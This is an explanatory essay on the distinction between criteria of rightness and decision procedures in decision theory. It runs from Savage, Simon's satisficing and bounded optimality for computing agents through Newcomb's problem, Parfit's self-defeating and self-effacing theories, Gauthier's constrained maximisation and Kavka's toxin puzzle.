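# Correct choices and methods of choosing: criterion of rightness and decision procedure in decision theory

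## The costs of calculation and the idea of bounded optimality, 1954 to 1997

A criterion of rightness is a standard that says what makes a choice correct, and a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. A person can meet the standard without having it in mind, or try to apply it and fail. Moral philosophers draw the distinction when they discuss utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much well-being they produce. Working out the effects of every act takes time and delays action, so a utilitarian may do better by choosing in some other way. The same problem arises in decision theory, the study of rational choice.

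Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave decision theory its standard form. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of consistency chooses as if they assigned a probability to every state of the world and a utility to every outcome, then picked the act with the highest expected utility. The axioms don't account for the effort needed to make one's preferences consistent.

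Savage used two proverbs to contrast his theory with its rival, as his son reports in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). His theory stood for looking before you leap, and the rival for crossing bridges when you come to them. Taken to the limit, looking first would mean settling today on a single plan for the rest of one's life that covered every contingency. Savage thought that ridiculous and confined the theory to what he called small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains the restriction by describing what people have to do before the axioms can hold. They make snap judgements about what they would believe if they learned various things, notice that some of the judgements clash, revise them, and check again. Savage did some of this himself in Paris, when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a set of gambles were inconsistent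 and he changed them. A small world is one where a person can finish this process in advance. Science is not such a world, and Binmore remarks that nobody thinks Newton should have allowed for velocities that don't simply add near the speed of light.

So the axioms describe a decision-maker who has already done the hard thinking. One could read the restriction to small worlds as a limit on where expected utility is the correct standard, or only as a limit on where anyone can use it as a method. Binmore reads it the first way and complains that most economists ignore it. The writers discussed next mostly read it the second way. They kept expected utility, or something near it, as the standard and asked what an agent who has little time and thinks slowly should do.

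### Simon on good enough choices and good methods

A year after Savage's book, the economist Herbert Simon wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that, under the classical theory, a chooser must attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs, and know either the outcome of each act or the probability of each possible outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or can do them, in choices of any complexity.

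His replacement begins with a much cruder scale of value. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and count every offer simply as satisfactory or not. Simon had more than one reply to the objection that this ignores the difference between $16,000 and $25,000. The most persuasive is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so never chooses between the two. The two-valued scale also shortens the search. The chooser picks out some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an act whose possible results all fall among them, and stops on finding one. Simon tried such a procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations, but he examined fewer than 100. A satisfactory act may not exist, or there may be more than one.

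Simon called this satisficing: set a threshold, the "aspiration level", and take an option that reaches it. At first, satisficing was only a way of choosing, not a new standard of correct choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that Simon did not abandon expected utility as the norm in his early writings, and that he described people as satisficing because they lack "the wits to maximize". But a badly set threshold can lead to a poor choice. A seller who settles for $15,000 in a street where buyers are paying $25,000 has followed the procedure and lost $10,000. Simon raised the question of how to set the acceptance price rationally and took it up in an appendix. Finding the *best* threshold is again a problem of optimising, but over thresholds instead of the original options.

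Two decades later Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, gave the contrast its general form. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals, given the conditions the agent faces. It is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. His example of substantive rationality is choosing the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional limits. Prices and limits fix the answer, and how anyone arrives at it does not matter. A shopper who hits on that diet by luck is therefore as substantively rational as one who finds it by linear programming. His example of procedural rationality is the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Comparing all the routes would reveal the shortest, but with many cities no computer could get through them all. Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution that nobody has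 a feasible way of finding, so a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about good methods.

Simon and his colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's production level from period to period. The general problem required far too much computation, so they assumed that costs followed a quadratic function. They did not believe this was true of real factories, but it made the optimum easy to calculate, and they expected the best decision in the model to be a decent one in the factory. Simon counted this as satisficing too. He conceded that one can redescribe it as optimising, by weighing the benefit of further computation against the resources it uses and working out when to stop. But he thought this description missed that the task had changed to devising a practicable computation.

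The distinction between substantive and procedural rationality matches only imperfectly the one between criterion of rightness and decision procedure, because calling behaviour procedurally rational already judges it, by a standard that applies to the deliberation and not to its result. Simon called computational mathematics a normative theory of procedures, and a procedure can fall short of it. In a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peano's axioms are the standard for arithmetic whatever the pupil's age, but nobody teaches from them, and the right way to teach a six-year-old differs from the right way to teach a forty-year-old. The curriculum is advice about meeting that standard, and such advice can be better or worse.

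### What a computation is worth

The statistician I. J. Good took an approach that Simon distrusted. Good had observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour are themselves costly to follow, and he later distinguished two types of rationality. Type I is conformity to the axioms of decision theory, ignoring the cost of inference. In Type II, the agent maximises expected utility after deducting that cost. *Selecting Computations* (2014) dates the formal idea to 1968, when Good, who had chess programs in mind, and the decision analyst James Matheson each noticed that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem. Unlike Simon's agent, Good's must estimate what more thought would bring. Simon had considered it one of the merits of satisficing that nobody has to estimate the cost of further information.

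In 1987 Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, developed Good's idea for computer systems that advise doctors. Exact reasoning about probabilities in a large network of diseases and symptoms can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and meanwhile the patient waits. Horvitz divided the value of running a program into an object-related part, the expected utility of the best act or result available to the doctor, and an inference-related part, which covers the cost of the delay and also the doctor's trouble in following the machine's reasons. Write *v* for the object-related attributes of the present situation and *r* for the inference-related ones, and v′ and r′ for the same things after more computing. The net value of the extra computation is then

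ΔV = Σ V(v′, r′) · p(v′ | r′) − V(v, r)

where the sum runs over the results that the computation might produce. It follows that a rough method can have a higher expected utility than the exact one, even when everyone knows that its answers are worse. Horvitz remarked that shortage of time can turn the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics. They need not give up anything to become so, because it is expected utility that recommends the heuristic.

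Horvitz also looked for algorithms suited to such an agent, ones whose answers improve steadily with time and eventually become exact. Computer scientists mostly studied how long a program takes to finish, as if an unfinished result had no value, but Horvitz pointed out that a partly sorted file can be of some use. These algorithms typically take longer to reach a complete solution, because producing usable results along the way takes extra work.

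Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the measure its usual name, the value of computation, in work they published in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their rule: perform the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, stop and take the act that now looks best. For a single computation *c*, the value is

VOC(c) = expected value of the act chosen after c − value of the act chosen now − cost of c

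Suppose the best act an agent has found so far is worth 10, and further thought has a 20% chance of turning up one worth 16. Otherwise the agent does what it would have done anyway. The expected gain from thinking, before costs, is 0.2 × (16 − 10) = 1.2. If thinking costs 1, the agent should think, because it gains 0.2 on average. If thinking costs 1.5, the agent should act at once, because it would lose 0.3 on average by thinking.

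On this measure, a computation has value only through its chance of changing the agent's choice. If it only makes the agent surer of what it was going to do anyway, it has no value, however much the agent learns from it. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that choosing computations by how much information they yield agrees with choosing them by their immediate effect on the decision when the agent's loss is logarithmic (a penalty based on the probability it gave to what turned out to be true), but not for decisions in general.

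An agent that applies the rule one step at a time can stop thinking too soon. Suppose, in the illustration, that the agent can discover the better act only after two steps of thought, each of which reduces the payoff by 0.5. The first step alone can't change the choice, so its value is −0.5 and the agent stops. But the two steps together are worth 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the agent should have continued. Later researchers dealt with this by treating deliberation as a sequential decision problem. The states are the agent's successive beliefs, the moves are the available computations and "stop and act", and the reward comes only at the end. The value of a computation then includes the value of the computations it makes possible. This formulation is correct, but solving it is usually much harder than applying the one-step rule, and can be harder than solving the original problem.

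The classical theory also assumes that an agent can always ignore the result of a computation, so the value of a computation is never negative before its cost is subtracted. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that agents built on language models violate this assumption. If an agent cannot set its own thoughts aside, extra thinking can do harm even before its cost is counted.

### Deciding how to decide

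An agent that follows Russell and Wefald's rule has to estimate the value of computations, and estimating is itself a computation. In the illustration, thinking at a cost of 1 left a surplus of 0.2. If the agent spends 0.3 on finding out that thinking is worthwhile, it ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had acted immediately. It could first work out whether the estimate is worth making, but that also has a cost, and there is no obvious place to stop. Savage suspected in 1967 that a theory of choice that included the cost of thinking might lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

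The regress seemed especially troubling for economists, who were explaining imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure they can manage. If the best act is hard to find, the best procedure presumably is too, so it was unclear why people who fail to find the act should be assumed to find the procedure. Lipman (1991) responded with a theorem in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*.

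Lipman imagines a person choosing between a sure $100 and the value of a function that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The person can see the definition and in that sense knows the function, but does not know what it pays. An economist who wants to predict the choice must therefore model both the person's uncertainty and the ways of reducing it, such as using a calculator. But the person may also be unsure whether the calculator can handle the problem. This new uncertainty brings new options, such as buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language, and the person may be unsure about those too.

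Let D₀ be the set of plain acts. D₁ adds every procedure for reducing the uncertainty about those acts, D₂ adds every procedure for reducing the uncertainty about the procedures in D₁, and so on. Lipman asks whether the sequence ever reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already contains every way of resolving the uncertainty about its own members. In general, even all the finite levels combined do not form one. A procedure that performs a computation from level one, then one from level two, and so on without end belongs to no finite level, yet it is an option for someone facing all of them. Lipman therefore extends the construction to the infinite ordinals of set theory and proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point. His proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can draw on, since otherwise the options would always outnumber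 those the model had allowed for. The limit can be infinite, so it excludes very little.

At the fixed point, the person has no higher level to consult. The model contains all of the person's options and how each one looks to them, so Lipman holds that we can only suppose they choose what looks best to them. An economist can assume an "optimal" procedure without contradiction.

Lipman's theorem is less than an agent stuck in the regress would want. Lipman says explicitly that the economist building the model climbs the levels, not the person modelled. The proof shows that a suitable set of options exists, but not how to construct it. "Optimal" here means best as the person perceives things, and that perception may be badly wrong. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some uncertainty always remains. The theorem removes an objection to a way of modelling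 people, but it contains no advice for the person with the 500-digit number and does not explain what would make it rational to stop thinking at one point and not at another. Everyone stops after finitely many steps, and Lin (2015) takes the real problem to be explaining why that should be rational.

### Bounded optimality

Horvitz had already used the phrase "bounded optimality" in 1987 to mean getting the most out of computation given the problems an agent can expect and the resources it has. He worried that the notion might not be well defined, because the best way to control a computation might depend on reasoning at any level, however high. He also worried that checking whether an agent had attained bounded optimality could use up the time it was trying to save. He expected designers to do most of the checking beforehand, though only partially.

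Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), found a definition that avoids the trouble. They stopped asking which act or which computation is best and asked which program is. Their definition has several ingredients. An agent, seen from outside, is a function from the history of what it has perceived to what it does next. A machine *M* can run only certain programs, the set L_M, because its memory is finite. Running a program *l* on *M* produces one particular agent function, Agent(l, M), and a slow program on a slow machine produces a function that does nothing for long stretches. Put that agent in an environment *E* and a history of events unfolds. A utility function *U* scores the history, and *V* is the resulting value, or the expected value if *E* is a class of environments with a probability for each. The bounded-optimal program is

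l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

In words, when the machine runs this program, the resulting agent does at least as well, in that environment and by that measure of utility, as the agent produced by any other program the machine can run.

The formula needs no separate penalty for computation, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs and the program's score already reflects any effect of a late answer. The regress does not arise either. If a program spends time estimating the value of its own computations, that work is part of what the formula scores, and it can raise or lower the result. The best program may be one that never reasons about its own computations.

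Russell and Subramanian applied the idea to a machine that sorts mail. The machine has to read the postcode on each letter. It has several recognition routines, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a sequence of these routines, and when time runs out the machine uses the best answer it has. Suppose, for illustration, that one routine takes 1 second and is right 70% of the time, another takes 2 seconds and is right 85% of the time, and a third takes 4 seconds and is right 95% of the time. With a fixed deadline of 3 seconds, the best program runs only the 2-second routine. If there is no deadline but each second takes 8 points off a routine's accuracy score, the routines score 62, 69 and 63, so the 2-second routine is again the best. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at 1.5 seconds or at 6, the best program runs the fastest routine and then the slowest. Its answer is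 70% likely to be right at the early deadline and 95% likely at the late one, an average of 82.5%. Running all three in order would take 7 seconds and average only 77.5%.

Before the first letter arrived, someone calculated whether another second of computation would be worthwhile, and the sorter runs the resulting sequence without repeating that calculation.

Exact bounded optimality is fragile. The best program for one processor may lose its place on a slightly different one, and proving that no other program does better is out of reach for all but simple machines. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker property on the model of complexity theory, where two algorithms count as equally good if their running times differ only by a constant factor. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal on *M* if there is some number *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,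 *l* on a machine *k* times faster does at least as well as any program whatever does on *M*. In symbols, there are a *k* and an n₀ such that for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity *n* above n₀,

V(Agent(l, kM), E, U, n) ≥ V(Agent(l′, M), E, U, n)

The weaker property is attractive because designers can sometimes construct programs that have it without knowing the deadline. A designer can take the best program for a deadline of 1 second, the best for 2 seconds, the best for 4, for 8, and so on, and run them one after another, always keeping the latest answer ready. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, a designer who had known that could have installed the best 5-second program. The 8-second program is at least as good, since it has more time, but the sequence completes it only after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. On a machine four times faster, that takes 3.75 seconds,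 which is within the deadline. Because each running time is double the one before, the total never exceeds four times the deadline, provided the deadline is at least as long as the shortest program's running time, so a machine four times faster fully compensates for not knowing the deadline.

How useful this guarantee is depends on the case. A post office can buy a faster machine, but an agent that has to act now on the hardware it has may fail even if it would be as good as the best when run four times faster. The definition also allows *k* to be any constant.

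### A standard for programs, and who applies it

In *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997) Russell compared bounded optimality with three other senses in which an agent might be called rational. A perfectly rational agent always maximises expected utility given its information, without taking any time to calculate, which no physical machine does in a complex environment. A calculatively rational agent would eventually find the act that was best when it started calculating. A chess program that searches the whole game is calculatively rational, but its time would run out long before it chose a move. Metalevel rationality is Good's Type II, in which the agent picks the best combination of computations and final act. Russell thought this no more attainable than perfect rationality, since reasoning about which computations to perform also takes time. A bounded-optimal agent does as well as its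 information and its machine permit. Only bounded optimality both ensures good behaviour in real time and is certain to be satisfied by some program, at least where the machine can hold only finitely many programs.

Bounded optimality is therefore a criterion for judging programs. A program can be bounded-optimal without anybody knowing it, just as an act can maximise utility without the agent knowing it. The definition gives no method for finding such a program. One could in principle test every program that fits in the machine, but a memory of only 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible contents. The bounded-optimal program is itself a decision procedure, and running it does not involve consulting the definition. The mail sorter, for example, contains no representation of *V*, and adding one would probably slow it down.

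The definition also does not apply to single acts. Suppose that the sorter with the 3-second deadline misreads a smudged 7 and sends the letter to the wrong town, and that the 4-second routine would have read it correctly. The act was a mistake by the ordinary standard that compares acts by their results, even though the program was the best one available. These verdicts do not conflict, because one is about the act and the other is about the program. Someone who wanted to call the misreading correct because the best program produced it would need a further principle that whatever the best program produces is correct, and Russell and Subramanian's definition does not contain one.

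The person who applies the definition is primarily a designer, who chooses among programs as other agents choose among acts. Whoever programs the sorter has weeks for the problem and a much bigger computer, and none of that effort appears in *V*. But designers are limited too, and they must also decide how long to keep looking for a better program. The question matters less for them because their effort is spread over every use of the program. For example, if a month's work is as great a loss as 1,000 misdirected letters, and the resulting program saves one letter in a hundred, the gain matches the loss after 100,000 letters, which a large sorting office handles quickly. Horvitz had also allowed for design effort in 1987, when he wrote that a full account of an agent's value should subtract what it cost to build, maintain and supply with knowledge. The argument is weaker for a problem that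 comes up only once, because the designer then has to deliberate nearly as much as the agent would have, and moving the work from one to the other saves little.

If a program has no designer, something else must have selected it, and the usual candidates are evolution and learning. Psychologists later relied on this assumption when they explained human judgement in experiments as a good use of limited computation. In such cases nobody applies the criterion to select the program, but an observer can use it to understand why a mind works as it does or to judge how far it falls short.

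The definition also leaves open where *E* comes from. A program that is optimal for the letters the designer expected may do badly with the letters that arrive, and one has to decide which letters to grade it on. The letters that reach the sorter at least do not depend on how its program works. An environment that contains someone able to predict the program responds to more than the program's acts, and a ranking of programs can then differ from a ranking of acts far more than it does in the case of a smudged 7.

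## Theories that advise against their own use, 1978 to 1994

The best-known environment of that kind is Newcomb's problem. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the person would take both. Causal decision theorists, who rank acts by the expected value of their effects, take both, because their choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. They nearly always get $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1 million.

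People who take only the opaque box, known as one-boxers, often ask two-boxers, who take both, why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, answered that if a good predictor pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. The philosopher David Lewis (1981) took the same side in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He pointed out that two-boxers have no million to take when they choose, so they have not turned one down. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the one-boxer's choice does not cause the money to be there.

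Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this reply. It looks as if they should. Whatever rationality turns out to require, a predictor could surely pay the people who do the opposite. Lewis found that the trick does not work against evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by their expected value conditional on the agent's doing them. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1 million, taking one box is better by that standard exactly when

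P(million | one box) > P(million | both boxes) + 0.001

Suppose the predictor announces a new policy of leaving the million for people who will make whichever choice evidential decision theory counts as irrational. If taking one box has the higher evidential expected value, the irrational choice is taking both. But then the predictor will almost certainly have left the million for those who take both and not for those who take one, so taking both has the higher value. If taking both has the higher value, the irrational choice is taking one box, so the predictor will almost certainly have left the million for those who take one, and taking one has the higher value. If the two values are equal, neither choice is irrational and the predictor leaves nothing, which makes taking both better by $1,000, so the values are not equal. Nobody can carry out the policy, because convincingly promising a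 large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational by the evidential standard.

A predictor can therefore enrich people whom causal decision theorists consider irrational even if it tells everyone beforehand, but it can enrich people whom evidential decision theorists consider irrational only if it keeps the plan secret. Lewis regretted this result and called the dispute a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its view of what the one-boxers' riches prove. *Richness and rationality* defends the same verdict. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer go further and conclude that the long-run sign of a rational person is creating wealth rather than having it.

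If a two-boxer hears about the game a week before the prediction, the contents of the box still depend on what sort of person the predictor will find. If a week's training would produce a reliable one-boxer, it would cause the million to be there, so causal decision theory favours the training. On the day, the trained person leaves $1,000 behind, which causal decision theory counts as a mistake. (Decision theorists later studied the same change in programs that rewrite themselves.) The theory therefore favours becoming someone who violates it. The philosopher Derek Parfit, writing mainly about egoism, gave the most thorough argument that this need not count against a theory.

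### Doing worse by never making a mistake

Parfit (1984) began *Reasons and Persons* with what he called the Self-interest Theory. It gives each person one supremely rational aim, that his or her own life go as well as possible. The theory implies that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Parfit described someone who never does this as "never self-denying". He called a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aims it sets makes that person achieve them less well.

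This definition covers a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and keeps misjudging his chances, but Parfit set such people aside as incompetent. He was interested in people who never choose the worse option and still do badly because of what they are like. His example is Kate, a writer who cares most about the quality of her books. Caring so much makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked less hard, but she would do that only if she cared much less about the books, and then the work would bore her and leave her even less happy.

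Parfit's other example has become known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver around stops, and the man offers a large reward for a ride, payable when they reach his home. The man is never self-denying, and he cannot lie convincingly. Once home, he would only lose by paying, so he knows he would not pay. The other driver can tell, and leaves him there for the night. Parfit argued that the man cannot get home by deciding to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man can decide to pay, he has stopped being never self-denying.

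Parfit denied that such cases count against the Self-interest Theory. The man has a bad night because of his disposition, which the theory does not require him to have. The theory does rank never being self-denying as the most rational disposition, but its aim is a good life, and being rational matters only so far as it contributes to one. If the man could make himself trustworthy, the theory would require him to do so. Parfit compared the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and is not to blame if the patient refuses and dies.

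The objection to a theory is stronger if the harm comes from people successfully doing what the theory requires. Parfit called such a theory *directly* self-defeating, and he allowed that this might refute it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two people have promised to help each other, and each will gain by breaking the promise whatever the other does. But both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it. If both follow the Self-interest Theory, both break it. Each has then done the best he could for himself given what the other did, so the theory is self-defeating for the pair but not for either individual.

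### Rational irrationality and blameless wrongdoing

Parfit argued that, on every plausible theory, a person can have most reason to become someone who acts irrationally, so what may seem a defect in the Self-interest Theory is not peculiar to it. He gave a case called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, named after Thomas Schelling, who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber tells a man to open his safe or watch his children die one at a time. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man gives in, the robber may well kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. The man takes a drug that causes brief madness. He then says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When tortured, he cries out in agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer influence the man, so the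 robber's best course is to run.

The man was rational to take the drug, and he would be irrational to end its effects while the robber is in the house, but what he does in the meantime is still irrational. Parfit called this rational irrationality. It disproves the general claim that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if someone rationally acquired the motive and would be irrational to lose it. Similarly, Kate's overwork is irrational, but she need not consider *herself* irrational, because the overwork results from desires that she would be irrational to give up.

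Consequentialists, who hold that people ought to do whatever makes the outcome best, face the same situation. Parfit thought that a world of pure do-gooders would probably go worse than one where people had other strong desires. Most happiness comes from loving particular people and from wanting to do one's own work well. Also, people who want someone dead find it easy to believe that killing him would be for the best, so a strong reluctance to kill does good even though it occasionally prevents the best act. Consequentialists should therefore not want everyone to be moved only by consequentialism.

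In Parfit's example, Clare loves her child and gives the child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. She acts wrongly by her own consequentialist standard. But she would also act wrongly if she rid herself of this love, because things go better on the whole when she has it. Parfit called her act blameless wrongdoing. She should not feel remorse or resolve to act differently next time.

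Parfit used a case with higher stakes to answer the suspicion that Clare doesn't really think she did anything wrong. If she saved her child and let several strangers die, she would believe that she had made the outcome much worse, which is what acting wrongly is on her theory. Her reason for not feeling remorse concerns her motive, so it doesn't cast doubt on her belief that the act was wrong.

Parfit gives a counterexample to the alternative view that an act is never wrong if it comes from a motive the person ought to have and ought not to lose. The counterexample does not depend on consequentialism. A man's enemy will kill the man's children unless the man performs an obscene act on film. The film would end the man's career if released, and he knows that the enemy will later use it to make him help with minor crimes. The enemy will also kill the children if the man gives up his career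 to escape the blackmail. The man ought to let the enemy film him, and he ought to remain someone who can be blackmailed. But he does wrong each time he helps with a crime merely to save his career.

### Theories that nobody should believe

Kate and Clare go on believing their theories while acting against them, which perhaps some people cannot do. Suppose that everyone is transparent, and that nobody can become trustworthy while thinking it irrational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for them. The Self-interest Theory then implies that people should get themselves to believe that keeping such promises is rational. Parfit imagined them hiring hypnotists to instil this belief. The hypnotists would also have to erase the memory of the treatment, because people could not keep a belief while remembering that they had acquired it for its usefulness. If the theory implied that everyone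 should do this, it would be *self-effacing*, meaning that people who followed it would end up not believing it.

Parfit's argument that a self-effacing theory may still be true has roughly these steps:

1. A theory of rationality is a claim about which acts are rational, and it succeeds by being true or by being the best justified, not by having believers.
2. A self-effacing theory implies that people should believe something else because of the good effects of believing it.
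3. The effects of believing a theory are not evidence about whether the theory is true.
4. People who follow a self-effacing theory, and therefore give it up, achieve its aims better than if they had kept it, so it does not fail by its own standard.
5. Self-effacement therefore shows neither that a theory is false nor that it fails by its own standard.

Parfit supported the third step with a story about Satan. Satan cannot affect which theory is correct, but he knows which it is and makes belief in it have bad effects by the theory's own standard. If utilitarianism is correct, everyone who believes it makes people worse off. If the correct theory forbids deceit and injustice, its believers become more deceitful and unjust. Nobody would say that these effects refute the theory.

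The first step is easier to resist, at least for moral theories. Some philosophers regard morality as something people construct, and agree with John Rawls that an acceptable moral theory must be one that everyone ought to accept and publicly acknowledge. This view rules out a self-effacing morality from the start. Parfit granted this and left the question open, saying it would take at least a book to decide. He conceded less about rationality. He wrote that it is natural to hope that the best theory of rationality is one people should believe, but that nobody is entitled to assume it.

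A critic could also try to use self-effacement to refute the Self-interest Theory by adding the principle that if it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, then the act *is* rational. Together, the theory and the principle imply that keeping a promise against your own interests is both rational and irrational, so one of them must be given up or revised. Parfit rejected the principle, while others wanted to keep something like it and revise the theory.

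### Gauthier's condition for cooperating

David Gauthier (1986) gave the most developed revision in *Morals by agreement*. He was answering Hobbes's Foole, who sees the benefit of making agreements but not why he should keep one when he would gain more by breaking it. Gauthier contrasted a straightforward maximiser, who always tries to get the most for himself, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people she takes to be like her and behaves as a straightforward maximiser towards everyone else. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility practically attainable in dealing with others, and that once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

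If everyone is transparent, there is a simple reason to become a constrained maximiser. Constrained maximisers cooperate with one another and refuse to cooperate with straightforward maximisers, so they do better when they meet each other and no worse otherwise. If everyone is opaque, straightforward maximisers can pose as trustworthy and do better. Gauthier thought that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

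Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, goes through his calculation for this case. Exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Each player gets *c* if both cooperate and *n* if neither does, where 1 > c > n > 0. The proportion of constrained maximisers in the population is *r*. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, with probability *q* she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser while he recognises what she is, and he exploits her.

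Everyone gets *n* unless something else happens. A constrained maximiser gains c − n if she cooperates, which has probability rp, and loses *n* if someone exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. Her expected payoff is

n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn

A straightforward maximiser improves on *n* only by finding a victim, which has probability rq and brings him an extra 1 − n. His expected payoff is

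n + rq(1 − n)

Hers is greater when rp(c − n) > rq(1 − n) + (1 − r)qn. Dividing both sides by rq(c − n) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n / [r(c − n)]

For payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the first term on the right is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second reduces to (1 − r)/r, so the condition is

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, successful recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation for them to do better than straightforward maximisers. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, it has to be more than eleven times as likely, and whatever their share of the population, it has to be more than twice as likely. Suppose that half are constrained maximisers and the probability of successful recognition is 0.8. If the probability of exploitation is 0.2, constrained maximisers have an expected payoff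 of about 0.43 and straightforward maximisers 0.40. If it rises to 0.3, constrained maximisers expect about 0.42 and straightforward maximisers about 0.43, so constrained maximisers do worse. Gauthier concluded that people who want to gain from cooperation must learn to tell whom they are dealing with, and that it is irrational to neglect this skill.

The calculation ignores cases where a constrained maximiser mistakes another for a cheat and takes advantage of her. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, allowed for such mistakes and found a deeper fault. The argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers and can treat *r* as a fact about the surroundings. If everybody is choosing a disposition rationally, *r* depends on what they choose, and none of them can use the formula to decide what to do.

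### From the disposition to the act

Parfit and Gauthier agree that the stranded man should become trustworthy if he can, provided that the disposition benefits him. They disagree about whether it is rational for him to hand over the money once he is safely home.

Gauthier at first argued from the Self-interest Theory. He claimed that people who start with it will find that they would do better to believe his theory, so they should adopt his, and he concluded that his theory was correct. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, finished in 1994, Parfit (2001) credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a short reply. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the Self-interest Theory is false, its implications about what people should believe do not matter, so the argument does not support Gauthier's theory in either case.

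Gauthier later stopped relying on the Self-interest Theory, but he still appealed to the advantages of believing his own theory. Parfit objected that those advantages are practical reasons for acquiring a belief and have no bearing on whether it is true. Gauthier had admitted something close to this when he imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality and granted that it would be rational to hold them.

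Gauthier's other argument came from a dispute with Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Both thought that a country could be rational to form the intention to retaliate if attacked, but Lewis denied that retaliating would then be rational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that such policies do not require the acts. The deterrent works through the intention, and if it works there is no retaliation. Likewise, the hitchhiker gets his ride because the driver can see that he is disposed to pay, and the payment is only a cost that comes with that disposition.

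The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a related view he called resolute choice. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what he will want later and discards any plan he would abandon. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out because he adopted it, even when he would choose differently if starting afresh. McClennen argued that the resolute chooser does better by his own preferences because he needs no hypnotist or other costly arrangement to bind himself. Parfit accepted that people might more easily become disposed to do an act if they believed it was rational. But someone who does not yet believe this cannot easily come to believe it just because the belief would be useful.

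### Promises, poison and threats

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, presents the dispute in a simple form. An eccentric billionaire offers a person $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make the person painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a machine detects the intention, the money is in the bank by morning, whether or not the person later drinks the toxin. By the afternoon, the person will have no reason to drink it. The person can foresee this at midnight, and so apparently cannot form the intention. Kavka concluded that people cannot intend to do something just because having the intention would benefit them; they need a reason to do it.

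Parfit's own test case involves threats between two people on a desert island who are transparent, meaning that each can see how the other is disposed to act. One has a bomb that would kill them both. He becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and uses this to make the other his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the master threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave knows the master will do it, but refuses, and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to refuse the coconut.

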